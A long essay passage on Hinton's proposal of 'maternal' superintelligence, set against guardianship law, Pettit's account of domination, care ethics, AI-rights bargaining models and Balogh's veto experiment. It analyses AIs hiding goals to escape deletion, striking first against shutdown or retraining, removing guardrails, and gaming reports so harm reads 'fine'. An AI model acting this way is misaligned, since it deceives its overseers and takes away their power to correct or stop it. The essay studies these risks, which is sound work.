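This is a good reply to Hume's moral claim. If rights came from usefulness and strength, a man would lose his when a stroke paralysed him, which hardly anyone believes. It is a weaker reply to Hume's prediction, because Nussbaum does not argue that the strong will always profit from treating the weak justly. She thinks that people cooperate partly from compassion and a love of justice, and that societies have to cultivate these feelings. A superintelligence that agreed with her would respect people who had nothing to offer it, but someone would first have to build such a system.

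Such an AI need not care about people in the way Hinton hopes. It might respect their rights without valuing their welfare for its own sake, as a judge can protect the rights of a defendant she dislikes. People might even prefer this, since an AI that was fond of them might overrule their foolish choices. Whether the motive was care or respect for rights, it would have to come from the AI's own values, because people would no longer have the power to make the AI treat them well.

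### Trading with AI

Some writers think that people could avoid the position of Hume's creatures by staying useful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as people, with a wide margin either way, and that want different things from their owners. The law now lets owners switch off or retrain such an AI, so the AI has a reason to strike first.

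They model this as a game between people and AIs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. People could attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, while an attack by the AI would mean disempowering people for good. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. A promise not to switch the AI off would not help much, because people would still gain by breaking it.

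Trade changes the payoffs because each exchange benefits both sides. People might supply computing power, for example, and receive a cure for a disease. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an honest exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. They also cite evidence from human history, including research that found less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had long traded with each other.

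The calculation leaves out discounting, the usual assumption that gains count for less the later they arrive. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general mean only that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange counted 1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3/0.01 = 300. The total passes 5,000 only if the drop from each exchange to the next is less than 0.06%. An AI that traded thousands of times a day might well discount that little between trades, but peace would depend on how much it valued later gains.

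Peace would also depend on trust. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs legal rights would help by showing them that people meant to cooperate.

### What people would still have to offer

Salib and Goldstein accept that the arrangement fails if people have nothing to sell. They hope human work could stay valuable even after AIs are better at every task. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes a full hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists call this Betty's comparative advantage. An AI might similarly pay people to maintain its machines, to free its computing power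 for something it valued more.

Whether this works depends on what the AI is short of. Human work doesn't use up computer chips, so an AI short of chips could conserve them by hiring people. But people need energy, and an AI short of energy would do better to take over the world's power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest a powerful AI might solve its energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors.

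Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people can own property, but an AI strong enough to take that property would pay rent only if it decided that doing so was worthwhile.

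The destruction a war would cause might restrain a stronger AI for a while. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful division that gives them more than that. But suppose the AI would win 99% of the time and the war would destroy only 1%. The AI could expect about 98% from fighting and people about 1%, so people could hold out for 2% at most. If AI had made the world a hundred times richer, 2% would still be twice what people have now. As the AI grew stronger, though, it could demand new terms until people had almost nothing left to bargain with.

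Salib and Goldstein mention that people could keep some leverage with a "dead hand" system, which would destroy resources the AI valued if it took over. This would let people make the AI feel their resentment, in Hume's phrase, but only until it learned to disable the system. They also want AIs to have legal duties and no right to copy or improve themselves freely. Courts could enforce these duties only while the AIs had something to lose in court. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and gained nothing from trade. They think only an extremely powerful AI would reach that point, but Hinton's argument is about such an AI.

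### Sekatskaya's Synthetic Social Contract

In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya extends the idea of a bargain to superintelligence. She argues that threatening AIs with deletion or retraining teaches them to hide what they want until they can escape. She proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would give AIs two basic rights. Deleting an AI would be a crime, and each AI would own its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computing power it needs to exist. In return, AIs would pay taxes, be subject to the law, and contribute to science and the economy. The two sides would gradually extend rights and relax constraints as they came to trust each other.

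Sekatskaya relies more on security and less on trade than Salib and Goldstein do. They object that people might break a bare promise not to switch AIs off whenever a better AI became available, and this objection applies to her first right. The right would also remove some of the leverage people have now. Introducing it gradually would help against an impatient AI, but a patient one could behave well until it no longer needed anyone's trust.

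Her answer to Hume is that AIs would depend on people to run power grids, make chips and maintain legal institutions. This dependence gives people leverage today, but she accepts that an advanced AI might eventually automate all physical work with robots. She doubts that it would then start a war, because war is risky and it could coexist peacefully with people instead. This reason is weaker once the AI can survive without people and is unlikely to lose.

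Sekatskaya also expects several superintelligent AIs to restrain one another, because each would want protection from the rest. They would have good reasons to protect each other's rights, but the game with groups A, B and C shows why they might not protect people's. She still hopes that AIs will keep values learned from human culture. She considers shared values the best outcome and does not claim that the contract guarantees peace.

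Both proposals are most promising for a period when AIs are strong enough to resist people but still need them. That period could last for years, and avoiding a war during it would be a large gain. Like the treaty of 1868, a bargain struck then would depend on one side keeping its word after it no longer needed to.

### Two meanings of "constitution"

AI developers also use the word "constitution" for a document that shapes how a model behaves. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, then learns from the results. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The document explains the values and character that Anthropic hopes Claude will have.

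The document forbids a few things outright, such as helping to make biological weapons, and asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development. But Anthropic gives reasons for most of what it asks, because it wants Claude to agree and not merely comply. It compares its use of the word "constitution" to the sense that means a person's basic nature.

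The two kinds of constitution differ most when the stronger party breaks the rules. If William III had taxed without consent, Parliament could have refused him money for his wars, and his opponents could have raised an army. If an AI escaped human control and ignored a constitution like Claude's, nobody could make it comply. The document would protect people only if training had given the AI the values described in it, so in this respect it is closer to Hinton's maternal care than to the Bill of Rights.

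Relying on values avoids Hume's objection, because an AI that valued people's welfare would have reason to treat them well even if they were weak and of no use to it. At present, though, Anthropic can also retrain Claude, much as an employer can discipline or dismiss a manager. Sekatskaya thinks this threat defeats the purpose of giving an AI values, because the AI will regard values imposed under threat as constraints to escape. She seems to overstate the conflict, since many children whose parents punished them for lying grow up to value honesty and still do after they leave home.

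A constitution's wording can't show whether an AI's values would last in the same way. The document describes what a developer wants an AI to value, and training may have produced something else.

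## Guardianship and the freedom of those cared for

A court can appoint a guardian to make decisions for an adult who cannot manage her own affairs, perhaps because of dementia or a severe intellectual disability. The judge cannot be sure what the guardian values, just as a developer cannot be sure what an AI values. The court hopes the guardian will care about this person, whom lawyers call the ward, but does not rely on it. It demands accounts and can dismiss a guardian who fails. Guardianship therefore combines care with outside control. But the ward loses the freedom to make some decisions herself, even when her guardian is kind.

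### How Texas appoints and supervises guardians

American states write their own guardianship laws. In Texas, anyone can ask a court to appoint a guardian by filing a sworn application under the Texas Estates Code's *General Procedure to Appoint Guardian*. The guardian may take charge of the ward's personal life, her property or both. *Findings and Proof Required* lets the judge appoint one only if there is clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that the person is incapacitated, that a guardian would be in her best interest, and that no alternative or support service would make one unnecessary. Under *Determination of Incapacity of Certain Adults*, the evidence must normally include repeated incidents in the past six months, so one foolish purchase is not enough.

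The threshold is high because a ward can lose so much. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, reports in *Guardianships* (2010) that American wards typically lose basic rights, such as the rights to vote, marry, sign contracts, sell a house or make medical decisions.

The guardian owes the ward a duty of loyalty, which means acting in her interest and not his own. Selling her house to a friend for less than it is worth would break this duty, even if she never noticed. *Annual Account and Other Exhibits and Reports* requires a guardian in charge of property to file a sworn account with the court each year, which is meant to expose such sales. *Filing and Consideration of Annual Account* bars the judge from approving the account without proof that money and securities on deposit are there. Most guardians of property also need a bond, an insurer's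 guarantee that can repay the ward if the guardian steals.

According to *Evaluation of Guardianship*, the judge must examine each ward's well-being at least once a year and check that the guardian's surety bond is still sound. A judge who grossly neglects this duty is liable for any harm it causes a ward. In some cases, a court investigator or visitor must also meet the ward in person every three years and record whether the ward wants their rights back.

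A judge can remove a guardian for theft, abuse, neglect, missing accounts or disobeying the court, under *Resignation, Removal, or Death of Guardian*. The ward can ask for this. A removed guardian must hand over the ward's property and give up control of her. *Findings Required* also lets the ward recover her rights by showing only that she is probably no longer incapacitated, so ending a guardianship takes less evidence than starting one.

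### When nobody checks

GAO examined 20 cases from 15 states and the District of Columbia in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In Missouri, a taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery became guardian to an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and embezzled more than $640,000, some of which he spent on a Hummer. County workers found the man in the guardian's basement, wearing an old shirt and a nappy. In Kansas, a social worker was guardian, therapist and landlord to the same woman, so he could pay himself from her money without anyone else seeing the bills.

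Courts failed to supervise the guardian in 12 of the 20 cases and failed to screen the guardian properly in six. A Colorado guardian filed no interim financial reports for three years. When the family complained, court examiners replied that they lacked the time and knowledge to deal with it. GAO also invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one using a dead person's Social Security number, and tried to have them certified as guardians in four states. In each state it either obtained certification or met the requirements.

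These findings do not show how common abuse is. GAO looked only at cases that had ended in a finding of guilt or liability, and favoured those involving professional guardians or large losses. It also chose four states that did not take applicants' fingerprints or require lengthy training. GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) reported that the extent of abuse nationwide was still unknown, partly because courts could not reliably say how many older adults had guardians.

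Texas has since begun to count failures of supervision. The *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* of the state's Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program covers 7,590 cases, 4,669 of them still active. In 1,569 (34%) of the active cases, the guardian had not filed everything the law requires. The reviewers also discovered that 474 wards were dead. A judge who had checked on every ward's well-being each year would already have known about all but the recent deaths.

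The 34% figure is not an average for Texas, since almost 90% of the cases came from 22 counties that the state had revisited because of their poor records. A missing account doesn't prove theft, either. In the two counties where reviewers completed a first inspection that year, they reported nine concerns about wards' well-being and no fraud or abuse. But they mainly read files, and guardians who mistreat a ward are unlikely to record it there.

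Other states have similar gaps. Florida's auditors found that the state had almost no way to oversee its 566 registered professional guardians, according to the Miami Herald, and an audit four years earlier had found much the same. In Minnesota, the Star Tribune reports, legislative auditors criticised a system that relies on wards to complain. This kind of oversight, which McCubbins and Schwartz compare to "fire alarms", works badly when the people who must complain have dementia.

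Closer checking does seem to help. In the Texas counties that reviewers visited again, compliance had improved by an average of 11%.

### Why courts can control guardians

Supervision works, when it does, because the court is stronger than the guardian. If a dismissed guardian refuses to give up a ward, the judge can send the police. Even a helpless ward can be safe, since she doesn't have to overpower or outwit anyone. This arrangement differs from Hinton's mother and baby because someone more powerful than both guardian and ward can step in if the guardian doesn't love the ward.

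Hinton seems to regard the lack of such a check as an advantage. *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026), a column criticising his proposal, quotes him as wanting AI mothers instead of AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". But a court can take a baby away from a mother who neglects it. Hinton presumably means that people will not be able to dismiss a superintelligence, so they should have one they would not need to dismiss. That may be right, but it means giving up the part of guardianship that protects wards from bad guardians.

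A court for superintelligences would have to be at least as strong as they are, so its judges would probably be AIs too. People would then depend on the judges' goodwill, much as they would depend on the goodwill of other AIs to enforce a constitution. The judges would also have to understand what they were judging, unlike the court examiners in Colorado who could not keep up with an accountant.

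### Helping people decide

Even an honest, well-supervised guardian takes decisions away from the ward. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and that states must give them the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which other people help a disabled person decide but do not decide for her.

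Texas passed a law on supported decision-making in 2015, although the United States has signed the convention without ratifying it. An adult with a disability can choose a supporter to help her understand her options and communicate her choice. The code's *Definitions* mentions choices about medical care, whom to live with and where to work. A supporter must "act loyally and without self-interest", according to *Form of Supported Decision-Making Agreement*, but *Authority of Supporter* leaves the decision to the adult. If she wants to rent a flat, her supporter can explain the lease and point out that the rent is high, but she can still sign it.

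In 2013 Jenny Hatch, a 29-year-old Virginia woman with Down syndrome, wanted to live with friends who employed her at their thrift shop. Her mother and stepfather wanted her in a group home and asked a court to make them her guardians, with power to decide where she lived. The judge instead made her friends her guardians for one year and told them to help her make her own decisions. Under her mother's authority, Hatch could have lost the choice of where to live even if her mother was kind and honest.

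The committee's position is harder to accept when the person is in a coma, or has dementia and keeps trying to walk into traffic. The committee says that when nobody can find out what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on what they think is best for her. Many governments consider this insufficient and have kept guardianship as a last resort. Canada reserved the right to keep it when it ratified the convention.

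Supported decision-making also has a weakness, because a supporter who knows much more than the adult can steer her by choosing what to explain, and no Texas court reviews his work each year. An AI could act as a supporter, and if it gave advice and left decisions to people, it would protect their freedom better than an AI that decided for them. But if it was as persuasive as Hinton expects, it might steer nearly all their decisions.

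### A kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that good treatment may not be enough to make someone free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he asks us to consider a slave whose kind master feeds him well, never beats him and lets him spend his days as he likes. Pettit thinks this slave is not free even though nobody interferes with him, because the master could start interfering tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it.

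Domination affects how people behave. The slave has good reason to watch his master's moods, flatter him and avoid asking for too much. In later work, Pettit adds that if freedom were only a lack of interference, the slave could become freer by getting better at flattery. This seems absurd, because he would be more comfortable but would have no more right to run his life.

Pettit does not think affection changes this. His example in *Just Freedom* (2014) is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and denies her very little, but the law of the time allowed him to deny her almost anything. For Pettit, a free person needs protection that does not depend on someone else staying kind.

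The British philosopher Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that nobody could be free by this standard. The law protects a citizen from a powerful neighbour only because enough other citizens support the law. If they all turned on her together, nothing would stop them. So if the power to interfere is enough for domination, the rest of society dominates each member. One reply is that millions of scattered people can't easily decide to act together, as a master can decide alone. That reply may show that people can be free among other humans, but it would not help people under a superintelligence, which could act as deliberately as any master and with much more power.

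On Pettit's account, people could not be free under a superintelligence they could not control, however much it cared about them. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that an AI mother's care would be unconditional, which would soften this conclusion. If he is right, people would not need to flatter the AI or fear its moods, and could contradict it without risk. They would escape the fear and servility that make a slave's life degrading, but they would still live as they liked only because the AI let them.

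### Whether a baby is dominated

Babies are a problem for Pettit's argument. A mother can interfere with her baby in almost every way, at any moment, yet few people would call the baby dominated. Pettit wants the law to restrain parents and teachers so that they cannot use their power over children arbitrarily. But suppose a mother and her newborn are alone on an island, with no law and no neighbours. The baby is in greater danger there, because nobody can help if the mother fails. It still seems odd to say that she has made the baby unfree.

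A better explanation is that a newborn has no plans for its life that its mother could override. Domination takes away a person's authority over her own choices, and a newborn can't yet exercise that authority. The mother's power becomes harder to justify as the child grows. Choosing a baby's clothes is part of looking after it, but a mother who still chooses clothes, a job and a husband for her 30-year-old daughter is dominating her, even if she chooses well.

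This matters for Hinton's comparison because adults, unlike babies, already have plans. They would still have careers, friendships and religions after a superintelligence arrived. Hinton might answer that it will be as far ahead of adults as a mother is of her baby, but a baby lacks plans however intelligent its mother is.

Guardianship law is based on the same principle. A Texas judge has to ask whether a person can manage her own affairs, not whether somebody else could manage them better. If greater skill were enough, a good accountant could become guardian to many of his neighbours. Most adults would pass the judge's test however intelligent AI became, and so would have a strong claim to keep making their own decisions.

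### Dependence as a normal part of life

Some philosophers think Pettit's ideal gives too much weight to independence. They work in the ethics of care, a tradition that starts from relationships in which one person looks after another. Eva Kittay, an American philosopher and the mother of Sesha Kittay, argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that everyone depends on others as a child, most people do again in illness or old age, and some do all their lives. A theory that treats independent adults as the normal case therefore leaves out much of human life.

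Kittay accepts that a carer has more power than the person she looks after, but does not think this alone is domination. In her view, a carer dominates someone when she misuses her power against that person's interests. Sesha could never have controlled her mother in the way Pettit requires, and it would be strange to conclude from this that even the best care could not have given her a decent life.

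Pettit and Kittay mean different things by "domination", so both can be right. The slave lacks authority that he could have exercised, and Sesha lost no such authority by being cared for. But a person under a powerful carer has reason to want protection before the carer does anything wrong, and a definition that counts only misuse doesn't cover the risk before then.

Care ethicists think only some kinds of help count as good care. Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), describes the carer as giving her full attention to the other person and letting his aims move her, for a time, as her own would. She adds that caring is incomplete until he receives it as care. An aunt who keeps giving her nephew piano lessons he hates may mean well, but on Noddings's account her caring is incomplete.

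Joan Tronto, a political scientist, makes a similar point in *Moral Boundaries* (1993). Good care requires noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently and paying attention to how the person responds. Tronto warns that carers easily come to believe they know best. She says they should consider the other person's position as that person describes it, rather than imagine how they would feel in it themselves.

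By this standard, a superintelligence would have to care about people's welfare, find out what they wanted, and give their wishes weight even when it disagreed. An AI that kept everyone healthy but never listened would be a poor carer. One that listened well might be very pleasant to live under, though it would still decide when to overrule people. Noddings and Tronto describe how it ought to use that power, but they don't give people a way to take it back.

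### Children who never grow up

A mother's authority over her child is easier to accept because it ends. At 18 the child can vote, sign a lease and act against her wishes. Good parents prepare for this by letting a child make more and more decisions, including some bad ones. People would not catch up with a superintelligence, so they might remain dependent on it all their lives, as most pets do on their owners.

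Hinton replies that a mother wants her child to realise its potential. According to BetaKit, his slide in Toronto also said that maternal AI would want people "to be happy". An AI that cared about people's potential would not treat keeping them sedated or entertained as care. It may also have to leave many decisions to them, since nobody learns to run a business or a country by watching someone else do it.

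But the reply leaves the AI to judge people's potential. If the AI thought people could never govern themselves well, it might see no reason to let them try, just as a parent sees no reason to let a toddler drive. Happiness and potential can also conflict. A young woman who leaves a comfortable home to become a war reporter may realise her potential but be miserable.

The mother of an adult might be a better model than the mother of a baby. She may love her son as much as ever, worry about his motorbike and tell him so, but she does not take away the keys. A superintelligence could behave like this, stepping in only to prevent a catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect because a grown son can look after himself and the law protects him from his mother, while people would have only the AI's own restraint to protect them.

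### Dignity, agency and the selfless mother

At Ai4 in 2025, Fei-Fei Li objected that Hinton asks people to accept too little. According to Egan, she defended human dignity and agency and said that she spoke as a mother as well as an inventor. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, an interview in Issues in Science and Technology, she said that AI has only the values of the people who make and use it, so they are responsible for developing and governing it well.

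Li and Hinton disagree mainly about what AI will become. If it remains a tool, people can keep control and do not need it to act as their mother. If it becomes an agent that people cannot control, calling it a tool will not restore their agency. Li identifies a real loss in Hinton's plan but does not explain how people would avoid it in the situation he expects. Her objection is most useful now, while people can still decide how much power to give AI.

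Other critics object to the picture of women in Hinton's proposal. Rogelberg described the proposal as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity", which was his magazine's phrase, not Hinton's. Boran calls the metaphor sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that women naturally sacrifice themselves. She also points out that a small, privileged group is building AI, and she would prefer governance and accountability to AI mothers.

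Hinton could meet part of this objection by saying "parent" instead of "mother", and the studies of fathers suggest that the change would not affect his argument. Self-sacrifice is harder to remove from the argument, because he wants an AI that cares more about people than about itself. Kittay argues that societies have long relied on carers, mostly women, while neglecting the carers' own needs. If an AI had interests, building it to put them last would raise the same complaint.

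Boran's demand for accountability is closer to guardianship than to motherhood. It is a good demand to make of the companies that build AI, because courts and governments are still stronger than those companies. But the demand leaves open who could hold a superintelligence to account.

### For whom safety is enough

Safety under a good carer is nearly all a newborn needs, because the carer isn't keeping it from another life it could lead. The same is largely true of someone with very advanced dementia. But both still need outsiders who can remove a bad carer, and GAO's cases show what can happen when those outsiders don't check.

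Most adults want freedom as well as safety. A person who has food, medicine and affection but can't decide where to live or how to vote has lost something that good care does not replace. Jenny Hatch cared enough about this freedom to fight her own mother in court. People differ in how much they mind losing it. Some might gladly hand over their finances but want to manage their own friendships, a choice that a supporter could respect and a guardian might not.

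Adults might still have reason to accept Hinton's proposal. He offers it as an alternative to being replaced, and life under a kind superintelligence would be far better than death under an indifferent one. A person can reasonably accept a guardian if she would otherwise starve. But a Texas judge may appoint a guardian only after considering the alternatives and finding that none is feasible. Hinton believes that people have no feasible alternative, because they will build superintelligence whatever anyone says. If they could still choose not to build it, or to build only AI they could control, the Texas rule would count against putting capable adults under a superintelligence's care.

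## Whether care would hold in a superhuman AI

If no court could dismiss a superintelligence, people would be safe under Hinton's proposal only as long as the AI cared about them. The AI could also rewrite its own mind, but Hinton argues that it would not change that care.

### Why an AI might refuse to stop caring

Hinton told Zhao that a caring AI could change its code to stop caring about people, but would not want to. He compared it to a mother who could switch off her maternal instincts. Her life might be easier without them, but she would probably refuse because her baby would suffer.

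The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a more general version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent judges every plan by the goals it has now, including a plan to change those goals. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent resists because it wants books to survive and can foresee that its altered self would burn them, even though that altered self would be content. This tendency to avoid changes to one's own goals is called goal preservation.

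There is some evidence that existing AI systems tend to preserve their values. In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) cites findings that AIs develop more coherent preferences as they become more capable, and that they resist arbitrary changes to their values.

But goal preservation would also protect bad goals. An AI that wanted only to win at chess would refuse maternal instincts for the same reason that a mother would refuse to lose hers. Hinton's argument therefore depends on the AI's care being right before it gains the power to rewrite itself. The care must be real and not just behaviour that earned approval in training, it must be aimed at what is actually good for people, and it must be stronger than the AI's other goals, which the AI would preserve too.

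Even an AI that wanted to keep its care could lose it by accident, perhaps while learning something new or building a successor it did not fully understand. Omohundro also acknowledged that an agent might change its goals deliberately, for example to make a threat more credible. A caring AI facing a ruthless rival might make itself more ruthless for people's sake.

Hinton also treats two questions as one when he imagines asking a mother whether she would like to turn off her maternal instincts and whether she would like to stop being annoyed by crying. Many mothers might say no to the first and yes to the second, provided they would still notice the cry and go to the baby. An AI could likewise keep its concern for people but stop finding their protests hard to bear. People might be just as safe, but they would have lost much of the influence that makes the baby Hinton's example of a weaker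 being controlling a stronger one.

### Whether care needs a body

The Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts are tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms, as TechCentral.ie reports. A computer has no hormones and has never given birth. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes writers who agree with Thagard but think biochemistry is only part of the problem. They add that simulated emotion is strategic.

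One reply is that people need a machine to act as a caring being would, whether or not it feels anything. Csaba Balogh, of Semmelweis University in Hungary, takes this view in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), describing the disposition he tries to create as "instinct-like only in function". An AI that valued people's welfare for its own sake and acted on that would protect them even if it had no feelings.

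Thagard's objection is still a useful warning to engineers. Several things sustain a mother's care, including hormones, the rewards of contact and her response to the baby's face and voice. If one is weak, the others may be enough. A designer who copied only her behaviour in ordinary conditions might leave out whatever sustains her care in hard ones.

The worry that an AI's kindness would be strategic is more serious, because an AI that was kind only to win approval would have no reason to be kind once approval stopped mattering. But whether its kindness is strategic depends on its motives, and biochemistry does not guarantee the right ones, since people with all the usual hormones can fake affection for a rich relative.

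### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun would rely more on how engineers build an AI than on what it comes to value. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn* quotes his proposal to "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they can act only to complete objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. Besides subservience and empathy, he wants many simple rules. According to The Decoder, one of his examples is that a robot should not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

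In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun explains how such a system plans. Its world model predicts the state of the world after a given action. People specify the state they want, and the system searches for a series of actions that leads to it. Guardrails would rule out some actions. For example, a robot clearing a table might choose a longer route to the sink because the shortest one would take a knife past a child's face.

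Such a rule has advantages over care because engineers can read and test it, and it would work even if training had given the robot poor values. But it covers only dangers that somebody thought of. A rule about knives doesn't protect anyone from a new drug, and a general rule against harming people requires the AI to judge what harms them. A mother can deal with a new hazard because she knows what she wants to prevent.

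Care also has an advantage over a guardrail if it is one of the AI's goals. An AI has a reason to keep its goals, but if it could rewrite its code, it would also have a reason to remove a guardrail that blocked its best plan for achieving them. LeCun would presumably answer that the architecture makes this impossible. That could work for a household robot, but with a superintelligence the engineers would have to close every way round the guardrail, including ways they had not imagined.

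### Balogh's experiment with thirsty people

Balogh reports that in November 2025 someone asked Hinton whether work on his proposal had begun, and Hinton answered, "Not really." A year later Balogh published a preprint describing a small attempt at it. He argues that before a machine can act as a mother, another machine must teach it to care, as a parent teaches a child. He therefore used a "mother" network to train a "child" network and then removed the mother.

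They live in a simple simulated world. At each step, one of a few people has a 50% chance of asking for water, and the child has two steps to bring it. The child earns a reward of 3 for bringing clean water to the right person. It can also earn a reward by working on a task of its own, which Balogh compares to playing a video game. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child must replace it before serving it. Letting a request expire counts as a harm, and giving anyone poisoned water counts as a worse harm.

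Balogh proves that a network trained only on its own task would behave identically if someone reversed the labels for help and harm, so concern for the thirsty person has to come from something other than that training. He then asks how to make that concern outweigh the task.

A fixed penalty for harm fails if the reward for the task is large enough. If the penalty for letting someone go thirsty is 10, the child will still do it once the reward for its task exceeds 3 + 10 = 13. A penalty of 1,000 only raises that threshold to 1,003. Balogh shows that a large enough penalty can work if the rewards have a known limit, but no fixed penalty works if the rewards have no limit.

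Another method is to multiply the value of every harmful action by a number below 1. Suppose the number is 0.5 and the task normally pays 1. With Balogh's settings, the rewards the child can expect after this step are worth about 31.2 now. Serving the water is therefore worth 3 + 31.2 = 34.2. If ignoring the request brings a single extra reward *J*, the child will ignore it when

*0.5(J + 1 + 31.2) > 34.2*

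which is when *J* is above about 36. A smaller multiplier makes the bribe more expensive but never impossible.

| Multiplier on harmful actions | Single reward that outbids it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 3,391 |
| 0.000001 | about 34 million |

Balogh therefore uses a veto. A separate part of the child scores each action from 0 to 1 for its effect on the people concerned, and the veto removes every action that scores below 0.5. The child then picks the remaining action it values most. If every action scores below 0.5, the child must choose from those with the highest score. A bigger reward for the task can't override the veto, because the child never compares the reward with the harm.

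The scores have to account for later effects. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, working on the task hurts nobody yet, but it leaves only one step, which is too few to replace the water and serve it. Balogh's final method gives this delay a score of 0.2, so the veto blocks it. An earlier version scored only immediate effects, and in one of five runs it let the child cause avoidable harm. Balogh had fixed the criteria for this test in advance, and he acknowledges that the test as a whole did not pass.

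The final version did much better. After the mother left, Balogh moved the child from a world with two people to one with four, and raised the task's reward from 2 to 60. In all five runs the veto blocked every action it should have, and harm stayed at the minimum possible, which was above zero because some starting positions left no harmless choice.

He also tested whether the scores would survive further learning. In a second simulated world, the child had to answer people without using a harmful word, while new training pushed its internal representations of harmful and harmless answers closer together. A protective rule accepted each change only if the child could still make every required judgement by a safe margin. Networks trained under this rule caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes across the two worlds. Without it, one network permitted harmful answers and two others sometimes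 blocked every action, even helpful ones.

These results depend on a correct model of a tiny world and a complete list of its harms. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, the old scores allowed some unsafe actions. He also did not test a child more capable than its mother, the case that matters to Hinton.

The design is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother's care. The child pursues its own reward among the actions the veto allows, and does not value the thirsty person's welfare for its own sake. Hinton's argument therefore gives the child no reason to keep the veto, and the child would get more reward without it. Balogh says that he has "no general result showing whether the child would choose to keep this mechanism". His proofs assume that something else protects the veto and the rule for updating the network, whereas Hinton's argument depends on an AI that would protect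 its own care.

### Care for the wrong thing

An AI could care sincerely and permanently about something that only resembles human welfare. Developers cannot put welfare itself into a training process, so they have to use signs of it, such as people's ratings or reports of how they feel. An AI might learn to value those signs instead.

Balogh shows how this could happen by giving the child a way to hide what it does. Hiding earns the child a large reward and leaves the thirsty person without water, but the report always reads "fine". A child that learned from the reports hid at almost every step. Reported harm fell to zero, while actual harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. A child that learned from the person's actual condition treated hiding as harmful whenever someone was waiting, although it was never told not to hide. This suggests training AI on people's actual condition rather than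 on reports of it. But Balogh's program could read each person's condition directly, whereas real developers have only reports, measurements and what people tell them.

Another of his findings shows how easily such a fault can go unnoticed. When he trained the mother only on what the child was currently doing, she judged that behaviour almost perfectly, but her error over all possible situations and actions was 13–27%. An AI could similarly seem to care in every situation its developers had seen and go wrong in the first unfamiliar one.

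Evolution solved this problem for mothers through an enormous number of failures. Mothers who cared for the wrong things tended to leave fewer descendants, yet some birds still feed cuckoo chicks. Developers have some advantages over evolution because they can run thousands of trials on weaker systems, keep records and work out why a trial failed. But they may have only one attempt with the first AI strong enough to stop them from correcting it, and it may behave differently from the weaker ones.

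It is also unclear what the right thing would be. Hinton told Zhao that the usual aim of aligning AI with human values makes little sense because people's values conflict. He compared it to drawing a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles. An AI that cared about everyone would face the same difficulty, because it would have to settle disputes over religion, war and how to bring up children, or decide to stay out of them.

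### Drift from one generation to the next

AIs will probably help to build their successors, so care might have to survive being passed on many times. Suppose each new generation keeps the care of the last with a probability of 0.99, independently of what happened before, and that care never returns once lost. The chance that it survives *n* generations is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 90% for 10 generations and 37% for 100. For care to have a 99% chance of surviving 100 generations, each generation would need to keep it with a probability of about 0.9999.

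Correction between generations would improve these odds. If inspectors caught and repaired nine out of ten losses of care before each new AI went into use, the risk per generation would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and care would have a 90% chance of lasting 100 generations. They might also repair some losses later. If the risk stayed at 1% but an uncaring generation had a 50% chance of having a caring successor, the chance that a given generation cared would settle at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 98%.

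Later repair may be harder. An AI that had stopped caring would try to preserve its new goals by resisting inspectors and building successors like itself. If it were also superintelligent, the 50% could fall to nearly zero.

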